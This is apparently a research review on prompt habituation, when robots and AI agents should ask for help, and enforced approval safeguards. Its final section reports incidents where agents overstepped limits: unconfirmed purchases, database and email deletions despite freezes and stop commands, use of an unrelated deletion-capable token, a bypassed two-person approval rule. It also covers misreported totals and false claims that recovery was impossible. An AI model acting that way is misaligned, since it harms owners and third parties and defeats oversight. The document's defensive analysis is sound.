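Of the 134 students who began the study, 102 took part for at least seven days. Each saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. Together they saw 7,248, of which 2,695 listed a risky permission. The 55 students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. The 47 students who saw polymorphic warnings, which varied among 16 designs, refused 87% at the start and 76% at the end.

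In the statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted, each fixed warning a student had already seen lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by a little under 3%, and each polymorphic warning lowered them by about 1%. Over about 70 fixed warnings, that is enough to take someone from refusing nearly nine risky apps in ten to refusing little more than half. This is a drop of about half a percentage point per warning, much less than the two points per request that Turan assumed. But these students saw about five warnings a day and had nights and weekends to recover.

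The study's main weakness is that students who installed a risky app suffered no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't signal real danger. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it was equally true for both groups, and the group with changing warnings still remained far more careful. That is a good reply regarding the 21-point difference, but it doesn't explain why the more careful group also became less careful, by 11 points.

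### Noticing that the text has changed

For someone supervising an agent, missing new information in a familiar window is a greater danger than dismissing a familiar warning. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested whether people notice such information. They paid online workers to answer the same dialogue box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first the only answer was "yes", and a status line reported how many boxes the worker had dismissed. Halfway through, the status line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early.

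Only 14% of the workers with the plain dialogue responded to the change the first time it appeared, and 61% never did. Among workers who had seen the dialogue just 22 times, 13% responded the first time, so most of the loss of attention had happened by then. Printing the line in yellow on black hardly helped.

Workers responded to the change far more often when they were forced to deal with the line. When they had to retype its contents before they could press "yes", 73% responded at once. When a highlight moved towards the line and the button was disabled for a few seconds, 59% did. These steps also took time. One version, which required people to sweep the mouse across the text, took a median of 37 seconds on first use and under five seconds after practice. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues note that annoyed workers may have had more reason to try the "no" button, which would exaggerate the benefit.

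This experiment had no low-exposure group, so it couldn't show how far repetition had lowered the rate. In *Harder to Ignore?* a year later, the same team (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues) added one. More exposure to the plain dialogue cut to a third the share of people who responded to the change, but it made no difference for two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text.

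People can miss important details even in a request they see only once during an experiment. In another part of the 2013 study, participants who thought they were reviewing online games saw a single request to install a plug-in. With the ordinary dialogue, 63% installed it when the publisher was Microsoft and 61% when it was "Miicr0s0ft", so the dialogue gave them almost no protection. Most of those who installed the suspicious version could not identify the publisher afterwards. When participants had to retype the publisher's name, 60% installed the genuine version and 32% the suspicious one.

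This is better evidence of a useful prompt than the rise in Chrome's adherence, because the retyping stopped the bad installation far more often than the good one. Still, about a third of people installed the fake, and most of them had identified its publisher correctly. In pilot tests, people who installed it despite identifying the publisher often said their antivirus software would protect them. Making a clue more noticeable doesn't help people who already notice it but draw the wrong conclusion.

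### Reminders in the clinic

Medical record systems also interrupt doctors and nurses with repeated alerts about drug interactions and reminders about overdue tests, and clinicians override many of them. They may do so because they are busy or because they see so many repeated alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these causes in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians.

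Repetition predicted whether clinicians accepted alerts, but workload, measured by numbers of patients and visits, did not. About a quarter of drug alerts and a third of reminders repeated one that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, and by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit.

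Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians' acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. If clinicians simply became numb to a familiar message, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. A reminder with familiar wording still gives clinicians new information when it concerns a new patient, though a second reminder about the same patient usually doesn't. The study is observational, and clinicians may accept alerts that are incorrect, but it suggests that a prompt can stay effective for a long time if it usually contains new information.

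### Inattention or a sensible choice

People may ignore repeated warnings because they cannot keep attending to them, even if they mean to, or because they have worked out that the warnings are almost always false alarms and stopped spending time on them.

To illustrate the second explanation, suppose that one certificate warning in 10,000 reflects an attack that would cost the user $500, and that reading a warning carefully takes 10 cents' worth of time. Reading saves at most 5 cents per warning, so a sensible person ignores them all. If one warning in 100 reflected such an attack, reading would save up to $5 per warning, and it would be reckless to ignore them.

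The browser data fit this well. People clicked through malware and phishing warnings, which are nearly always right, far less often than Chrome's certificate warnings. The clickthrough rate for Chrome's malware warning also varied by week, from 11.2% to 24.9%. Akhawe and Felt think this happened because Chrome blocked a whole page if it loaded even one advertisement from a site listed for malware, and visitors who trusted the page did not believe the warning.

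Expertise doesn't reliably make people more likely to heed warnings. In *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues observe that even experts dismiss warnings they understand but consider unimportant. Firefox users on Linux, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. But Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users did.

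Other results don't fit this explanation well. In the phone experiment, changing the warning's appearance, for example by making it jiggle, preserved 21 points of adherence, but a new appearance gives people no reason to reconsider a warning they have concluded is meaningless. A break shouldn't change their minds either, yet the odds of refusing a risky app roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, although this result only just passed the usual statistical threshold. People's failure to notice a changed line of text is weaker evidence than it looks, because the status line had been useless every time before and the researchers had asked for speed, so it was reasonable not to read it.

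The two explanations call for different fixes. If people dismiss warnings out of inattention, then changing how warnings look, requiring an action or giving people a break from warnings should restore scrutiny, even if false alarms stay as common. If people dismiss warnings rationally, those measures mostly add to the burden, and the designer has to remove false alarms or make each warning quicker to judge. Vance and colleagues varied the appearance of the warnings and kept their harmlessness constant. An experiment that instead varied the share of warnings that signal real danger, while keeping their number and appearance constant, would show how much people respond to accuracy.

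The present evidence suggests that both habituation and learning occur. In the phone experiment, adherence to warnings that always looked the same fell by 32 percentage points, and varying their appearance prevented about two-thirds of that drop. The remaining third could be due to learning, or to habituation that the new designs failed to prevent.

Chrome's redesign succeeded without reducing false alarms, and it changed a warning that people rarely saw, so neither explanation accounts for its success. Many users apparently follow a clear recommendation. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with simulated mobile payments. In an experiment with 42 students, adding a fraud warning increased decision time from 1.7 to 2.4 seconds but did not make students more likely to refuse, so a longer decision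 time is poor evidence that a prompt has changed anyone's mind. In a second experiment with 47 students, red warnings led to more refusals than blue ones, and commands led to more refusals than explanations.

### From warnings to approval prompts

Chrome shows a certificate warning because something has gone wrong, so it can safely recommend leaving the site. An agent's approval prompt usually concerns a step in a task that the principal assigned, and the answer is usually yes. A harness that highlighted "deny" in bright blue would probably get more refusals, as Chrome did, but most of them would block work that the principal wanted. The large gains from opinionated design are therefore the result that transfers least well to approval prompts, except for actions that a principal almost never wants, such as deleting a backup.

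The findings on repetition probably transfer better to AI agents, and may understate the problem. Chrome users saw about one certificate warning a month and the students saw about five permission warnings a day, whereas a coding agent can ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. That rate is closer to the artificial experiments with rapid repetition, where only 13% of people responded to a change after 22 exposures. The agent's permission windows also look alike whether it is asking to list files or erase them. However, the person supervising an agent has a stake in the result, unlike the workers who were paid 50 cents to dismiss boxes.

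Retyping looks like the most promising technique to borrow. A harness could require the principal to type a purchase amount or the name of the folder the agent is about to delete. But five extra seconds on each of 500 prompts would add about 42 minutes, so retyping suits rare actions with a large possible loss. It also works only if the prompt shows the dangerous detail, so it wouldn't help with a setup script.

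Some settings let an agent repeat an approved kind of action without asking, much as Firefox let users store exceptions. These settings remove the repeated prompts that get people into the habit of clicking yes. But a Firefox exception covered one certificate on one website, which stayed the same on every visit. Permission to run a certain command also covers later uses with different files and different consequences, so the principal may have approved more than they considered.

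People can sometimes judge an agent's request more easily than a certificate error. A traveller knows whether they want the 6:30 flight, but hardly anyone can tell an attack from a badly configured server. If people often approved bad requests that they were able to judge, that would suggest inattention, and a better prompt might fix it. But when they can't interpret a request, such as a long shell command, approving it without reading may be sensible. Even if people approve nearly all of a coding agent's requests, they may be careless, or the requests may simply have been harmless. To find out which, a designer has to include some requests that ought to be refused and count how many people refuse them.

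## Robots and learning systems that ask in unfamiliar situations

A person can judge only the requests that an agent decides to make. LookOut and Friday each handled a narrow kind of decision, so their designers could list the possible situations in advance, but a robot that takes instructions in a kitchen encounters situations that nobody listed. Researchers have mostly given such systems one of two triggers for asking. An uncertainty trigger makes the system ask when several actions look plausible, and a novelty trigger makes it ask when the situation is unlike those it has learned from. The two often coincide, but a system can be confident in an unfamiliar situation, and then only a novelty trigger would make it ask.

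### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. In the paper's introductory example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language models KnowNo ran on are now obsolete, but later systems still build on its design.

The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each option's letter becomes that option's score. Scoring whole sentences instead would put longer options at a disadvantage, because longer sentences get lower probabilities.

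These scores are unreliable because language models are often overconfident, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off using past cases where the right answer is known. Suppose there are 400 such cases and the user wants the right option to be kept 85% of the time. The cut-off is the highest value that the right option's score reached in at least 341 of the cases. The number 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up, where the extra case is the new one. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its right option's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401, so it has at least an 85% chance of reaching the cut-off.

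Here is a simplified case with four options and a cut-off of 0.20:

| Option | Score | Survives? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.62 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.25 | Yes |
| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.08 | No |
| Something else | 0.05 | No |

Two options meet the cut-off, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the scores had been 0.78, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04, only one option would have met it and the robot would have acted without asking. If people always answer correctly, the robot chooses wrongly only when the right option misses the cut-off, which happens at most 15% of the time.

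Tasks with several steps need an adjustment because each step depends on the earlier ones. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one case and use the lowest score that the right action received at any step.

Like any fixed confidence threshold, the cut-off does not depend on how bad a mistake would be. A user who worries that a metal bowl will start a fire can require a lower failure rate, but the robot will then also ask more often about harmless tasks in the same set, such as moving a block across a table.

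### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One sorted three food items according to a simulated person's tastes, and the other put away or threw out objects in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of score until their total score passes a set level. They tuned the simpler method to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did, so that they could compare how often each asked for help.

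| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

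Asking nearly doubled the number of sorting tasks the robot completed, but it needed help in almost every trial. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so it might ask fewer questions in an ordinary household. In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks against a target of 85%, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out the chosen plan and the guarantee covers only the choice of plan.

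The guarantee holds with a worse model, but the robot asks more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still chose the right plan in 87% of the kitchen scenarios, and it asked in 86% of them.

Later work has tried to make robots ask fewer questions and to account for failures of the robot arm. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planning model further so that it more often has only one option left when it makes a decision, which substantially reduced the share of steps that needed a person.

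In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) object that KnowNo assumes the robot can do whatever it decides to do. Their robot predicts the results of ten possible movements, describes them in words and applies conformal prediction to the descriptions plus "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot acts, and if several options remain, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and uses the corrections to improve. In a task of placing a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. That count treats a spoken question as a single step, so it measures physical effort better than interruption.

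### Predicting errors and detecting novelty

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) compared several triggers on the same simulated robot arm. The arm's model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, using stored demonstrations that resemble the current scene. They trained a small add-on to predict how much the next movement would differ from an expert's. For each trigger with a threshold, they ran the robot on separate calibration tasks, kept the thresholds that met a target success rate, and chose the one that led to the fewest requests.

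| When the robot asks | Tasks completed | Decisions handed to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| The scene looks unlike the stored demonstrations | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| The model spreads its probability over many movements | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| The add-on predicts a large error | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The robot asked for help more often with the novelty trigger than with the error predictor, and it completed fewer tasks. It also asked more often than with the random trigger, so these figures don't show whether the novelty trigger led it to ask at better moments than chance would. A robot doesn't need help in an odd-looking scene if it already knows the movement. It can also fail in a familiar scene. In one test, the robot found relevant demonstrations of putting a bowl on a cabinet but still moved the bowl away from the cabinet.

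The expert here was another program, which took over half of the robot arm's decisions. No person could do that, and the help raised success by only nine points. The robot asked less over time as Liu and colleagues added the expert's corrections to its stored demonstrations. However, each addition changed how the robot behaved, so they had to recalibrate the threshold on new tasks every time.

### Why the guarantee is weakest in new situations

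Conformal prediction assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that it wouldn't stand out if it were shuffled in among them. This is reasonable for a 401st task in the same kitchen. But if the robot moves to a hospital pharmacy, the right option might reach the cut-off only 60% of the time, and the robot wouldn't necessarily ask more often. If it gives one wrong option a score of 0.90, only that option reaches the cut-off, and the robot acts on it without asking.

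*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves that the guaranteed rate falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. An 85% guarantee falls to roughly 55% at a distance of 0.3 and to zero at 0.85. Actual rates in the paper's tests stayed well above this lower bound. To use the theorem, a designer has to know the distance, which requires data from the new setting.

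Real shifts in data can greatly reduce coverage, the share of cases in which the surviving options include the right one. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 period, aimed for 90% coverage. Coverage was between 83.6% and 99.9% on data like the calibration data, and between 12% and 100% on later data. Two standard tests for a change in the data were positive on every task, so an agent that asked whenever such a test was positive would have asked even on tasks where coverage had held up.

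An agent that asks for help only when it is uncertain can miss mistakes it is confident about. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level, then tested on levels where the coin had been moved. The agent could ask an expert program for help when it gave its preferred move an unusually low probability. This improved its results even when it asked rarely, but it tended to start asking only after it had gone wrong. It had learned to run to the end of the level, and moving the coin did not make it doubt that.

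### When some errors cannot be undone

Asking late is tolerable if someone can repair the damage. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) taught simulated robots to recognise states they couldn't get out of alone and to call for help if they entered one. For example, if a robot pushes an object off the table, a person can put it back. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider errors that nobody can repair, which they call catastrophes.

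In one model, the agent faces one situation at each of T steps. It either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

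As T grows, the agent should become almost as safe over the whole run as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks should fall towards zero. To make this possible at all, Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

added risk from copying the mentor's action in another situation ≤ k × distance between the situations

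Here k is a constant that says how quickly advice goes bad with distance.

Even with this assumption, they prove that for any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps, there are environments in which its chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, although the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. A coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If k is 1, the average wrong guess carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is less than 1 in 50,000.

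Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* as proof that agents must query at a linear rate (on a steady share of steps) or risk catastrophe. This is true in the worst case, but the proof assumes a mentor whose answers follow no pattern from one section to the next, and most human supervisors are more predictable than that.

The positive result covers predictable mentors. The agent must know a class of policies (rules that assign an action to each situation) that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn. One version of this condition requires that the class have a finite VC dimension and that situations not concentrate too heavily in a small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every possible combination of answers, so if it is finite, enough answers begin to constrain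 the rest. The other version requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that covers even situations chosen by an adversary. Under either version, and with local generalization, both the agent's extra risk and its rate of asking go to zero.

The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too different from every past situation in which the mentor took that action. An agent about to delete a file would therefore ask if the case didn't resemble any of the mentor's earlier deletions closely enough, even if the file was familiar in other ways.

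The first procedure limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how bad each can be. If the agent makes 20 mistakes in a run, k is 0.5 and the permitted distance is 0.001, the mistakes add at most 20 × 0.5 × 0.001, or one percentage point, to the risk of catastrophe. Without the distance check, a single mistake in an unfamiliar situation could be catastrophic.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also get work done. The difficulty is the number of questions, which over T steps grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent running for a million steps would ask on about 3% of them when n is 1, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. Their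 agent starts with no knowledge and must cover the whole space of situations by asking, so they suggest that one starting with existing data could ask much less.

The theorems also assume that the agent can measure distance perfectly and that the mentor answers the thousandth question as carefully as the first. The phone experiment by Vance and colleagues gives good reason to doubt the second assumption.

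### Measuring novelty for a software agent

An agent that uses software tools could start with its own log, which the harness can search to see whether the agent has used this tool on this kind of target for this principal before. The search takes little computation, but someone has to decide what counts as the same kind. An agent that treats every new file name as unfamiliar will ask too often, while one that treats all deletions as the same kind will consider deleting a database familiar once it has been approved to delete a temporary file.

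A graded measure of distance seems more flexible, but commands with similar text can have very different effects. Language models can represent a command as a list of numbers, with similar commands close together, and the harness could measure the distance to the nearest approved one. The folder names "./tmp" and "/tmp" differ by one character, but the first is usually a scratch folder inside a project and the second belongs to the whole computer. Plaut and colleagues discuss the same problem with spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure has to place them far apart.

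It is probably better to compare actions by their effects: which files change, who receives the message, how much money leaves the account and whether a backup exists. Sending a message to a new client would then count as very different from sending the same message to a colleague. But the harness has to work out the effects before the action runs, which is easy for a payment and hard for a setup script.

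Another option is to predict errors directly, as the robot arm's add-on did. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes a detector that reads the model's internal state as the model writes a tool call and estimates how likely the call is to be wrong. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the harness can block the call or ask the user to confirm it. The detector adds almost no computing time, but the tests focused on mathematical tools, and a detector trained on familiar errors may miss errors in a new setting.

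Asking the model how confident it is works less well. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. They also show that accurate confidence at each step isn't enough to predict whether the whole task will succeed. If an agent is right 90% of the time at each of ten steps, it completes 35% of tasks when the errors are independent. It completes 90% if the errors always fall in the same tasks, and can fail every time if each error falls in a different task.

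When an agent works with others, their messages can make its situation unfamiliar even if the task stays the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated language models that answered questions alone, then showed them other agents' answers. When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. A novelty detector that looked only at the questions would have found nothing unusual, because the questions hadn't changed.

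Reading an unfamiliar document is usually harmless, so a harness could apply the novelty trigger only to actions that change something outside the agent's workspace. That would remove many needless questions, but the agent could still misread the document.

Every measure requires a record of situations in which someone made a sound judgment. Ren and colleagues spent about four hours labelling 400 examples for their sorting robot. A software agent can get this record with less effort from its history of approval prompts, but the principal may have approved some commands without reading them. If one of those commands was dangerous, the log still records it as safe and familiar, and the agent won't ask about the next one like it.

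## Agents that deleted or bought things without asking

Commercial agents can spend their owners' money or erase a company's records, which none of the robots in these experiments could do. In four incidents between February 2025 and April 2026, such agents made unwanted purchases or deletions. In each case, the agent already had a rule or an instruction against acting on its own.

### Eggs for $31.43

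Operator was an OpenAI agent that clicked and typed in its own web browser. *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes how the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, a delivery service, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, Fowler's phone showed an alert for a purchase. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 7 February 2025.

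The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase only afterwards and gave the total as $19.68. Fowler received the eggs and does not mention a refund.

OpenAI's rules required Operator to get confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This suggests that the failure had happened before, and that OpenAI relied on the model to recognise when to ask. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. AARP reports that ChatGPT's later agent mode asks before making purchases.

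Operator often interrupted Fowler. When asked to find a cheaper internet plan, it stopped after 30 seconds for a login, and Fowler lists such constant pauses among its biggest limitations. It needed that login to continue. At the Instacart checkout, however, it already had an address and a card, and nothing on the page prevented it from buying without Fowler's permission.

By the earlier formula, asking was clearly worthwhile. If an interruption costs $1 and Fowler would catch 90% of unwanted purchases, the agent should ask whenever the chance that the purchase is unwanted exceeds about 3.5%. That chance is surely much higher when the user has only asked for a price.

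### A code freeze that Replit could not enforce

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used it to build an app and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Lemkin announced the loss on 18 July 2025. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

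The freeze existed only as messages to the agent, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The app also used a single database for testing and live data. On 20 July, Lemkin complained online that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service, and the agent broke another freeze seconds later. SaaStr says Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but The Register quotes his remark about the eleven warnings after describing a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

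After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback, including for database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action without any reliable record of what produced it. This agent had also just been wrong about whether the data still existed.

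Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr objects that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent returns to work. Separating the databases is a stronger safeguard because it protects the live data even if the agent ignores the freeze. For most apps, Replit now lets the agent view production data only through a read-only copy. Before it applies database changes from an update a user publishes, Replit flags any that could remove data.

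### An instruction lost in a large inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can manage its owner's email and calendar and takes instructions by chat. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, describes asking it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and telling it, "don't action until I tell you to."

This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses earlier parts of a conversation because the model can process only so much text at once. Yue says the agent lost her instruction during this step. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It kept running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for older emails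 not on its list to keep. Yue ran to the computer and shut down the processes.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but not whether Yue recovered them. She may have been able to, because the commands moved the emails to the trash. Yue attributed the deletions to compaction, but that explanation may be incomplete. She had deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she found in OpenClaw's files, but thought she might have missed something.

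Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue about OpenClaw's existing hard-coded "stop" message, which the software obeys without leaving the decision to the model. Yue's messages were apparently too wordy to trigger it. A release a few days later, OpenClaw (2026), added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and stop words in other languages. The phrase must still be the whole message, so a message that adds an explanation may go to the model without triggering the stop.

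Even a clear message to stop can reach an agent too late. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that by default the software now tries to pass new messages to the agent while it works. In two other modes, ordinary messages wait until the current run has finished.

After the deletions, the agent apologised and wrote that it had saved a hard rule to get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but the model might still not follow it.

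### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

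The agent searched for an API token, a password that lets software control a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. After a single request, Railway deleted the volume, which contained the production database, along with the backups that PocketOS could see. Crane says this took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent cited an instruction not to run destructive git commands unless the user requested them, and another not to guess. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the first rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, though the deletion clearly went against its purpose. The agent also said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be true, but it deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's account of panicking. Crane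 does not say whether Cursor's settings required approval for such commands. Railway's API did not require confirmation.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane posted before the data was recovered. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that, according to Railway, the company recovered the whole database and also keeps separate offsite backups for disasters. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. The main harm was therefore the disruption, which fell partly on rental companies and their customers, who had not used the agent.

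Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says customers could not restrict what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the broadest kind was the easiest to create. Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, and the company extended the same window to deletions made through its API. Neither account mentions a change by Cursor.

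### Which trigger would have made them ask

| Agent | Triggers that fit | Triggers that might have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Going beyond the task | Cost, if the limit was $100 |
| Replit's agent | Going beyond the task | Irreversibility, because rollback was available |
| OpenClaw | Going beyond the task | Irreversibility, because the emails went to the trash; novelty, after weeks of similar work |
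| Cursor's agent | Going beyond the task, irreversibility, novelty | Uncertainty, if the model was confident that it was deleting test data |

Checking whether the action went beyond the task would have caught all four cases, but this check is the hardest to automate. Software can look up a price or recognise a deletion command, but it has to interpret a request for "the cheapest" eggs to judge whether a purchase falls within it. Lemkin and Yue shouldn't have needed any trigger, because both had explicitly told their agents to wait for permission.

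The agents failed for different reasons. Operator didn't apply a standing rule, Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction, and OpenClaw, if Yue is right, lost an instruction it had been given. Cursor's agent chose a poor way to fix a login problem and then acted on an assumption it could have checked.

All four agents also had access that made the harm possible, and at least two of them could have done their jobs without it. Replit's agent could have built the app with a test database, and Cursor's agent didn't need a token that could delete production data. Removing that access would have prevented those losses without requiring the agents to ask more questions.

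Limiting an agent's access works less well for email and shopping. Yue could have given OpenClaw read-only access to make suggestions, but she presumably wanted it to carry out the ones she approved. Operator needed logged-in accounts to compare delivery prices, and some users would want it to buy the eggs. If an agent sometimes needs the power to delete or buy, something has to stop it when it tries to use that power.

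### An instruction to ask and an enforced stop

An instruction to ask is text in the model's input. It makes the model more likely to ask, but if the model issues a command without asking, the harness still runs it. Crane describes such instructions as "advisory, not enforcing".

With an enforced stop, the harness checks each command before running it and holds any that match a rule until the person approves. If Yue's harness had held every command that moved email to the trash, the first deletion would have waited for her approval even if the agent had lost her instruction.

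The harness has to recognise the dangerous action, though. Cursor's agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, so a harness that checked only for file deletions and destructive git commands would have missed it. Railway's server was better placed to intervene because it could identify the request as a volume deletion.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name might make a person pay more attention, as retyping did in the experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, but an agent can type it too. An agent with access to its owner's email could approve its own request, so the approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use.

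An agent with excess permissions can bypass even a strict approval rule. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. The agent bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Railway chose a 48-hour delay instead of a confirmation. Abdelwahab points out that automated deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out authorised requests, and a script cannot wait for someone to answer a prompt in the middle of the night. The delay makes most mistakes reversible without requiring anyone's approval. But someone has to notice the mistake within 48 hours, and a company may be without its database until they do.

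### Why interrupting comes too late

Some developers let an agent proceed because they expect a person to watch and step in. This works only if the person can notice the problem, understand it and reach the controls before the agent finishes. The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of it. Users of Electric Elves took an average of five minutes to answer a question at a workstation, which is more than 30 times as long as the deletion took.

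Interrupting an agent can still help when the harm builds up over many actions. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second and its owner needs four minutes to stop it. By then 480 emails are gone, which is nearly everything in an inbox of 500 but only a small part of one with 10,000. A purchase or the deletion of a whole database happens in a single action, so the owner can't stop it partway.

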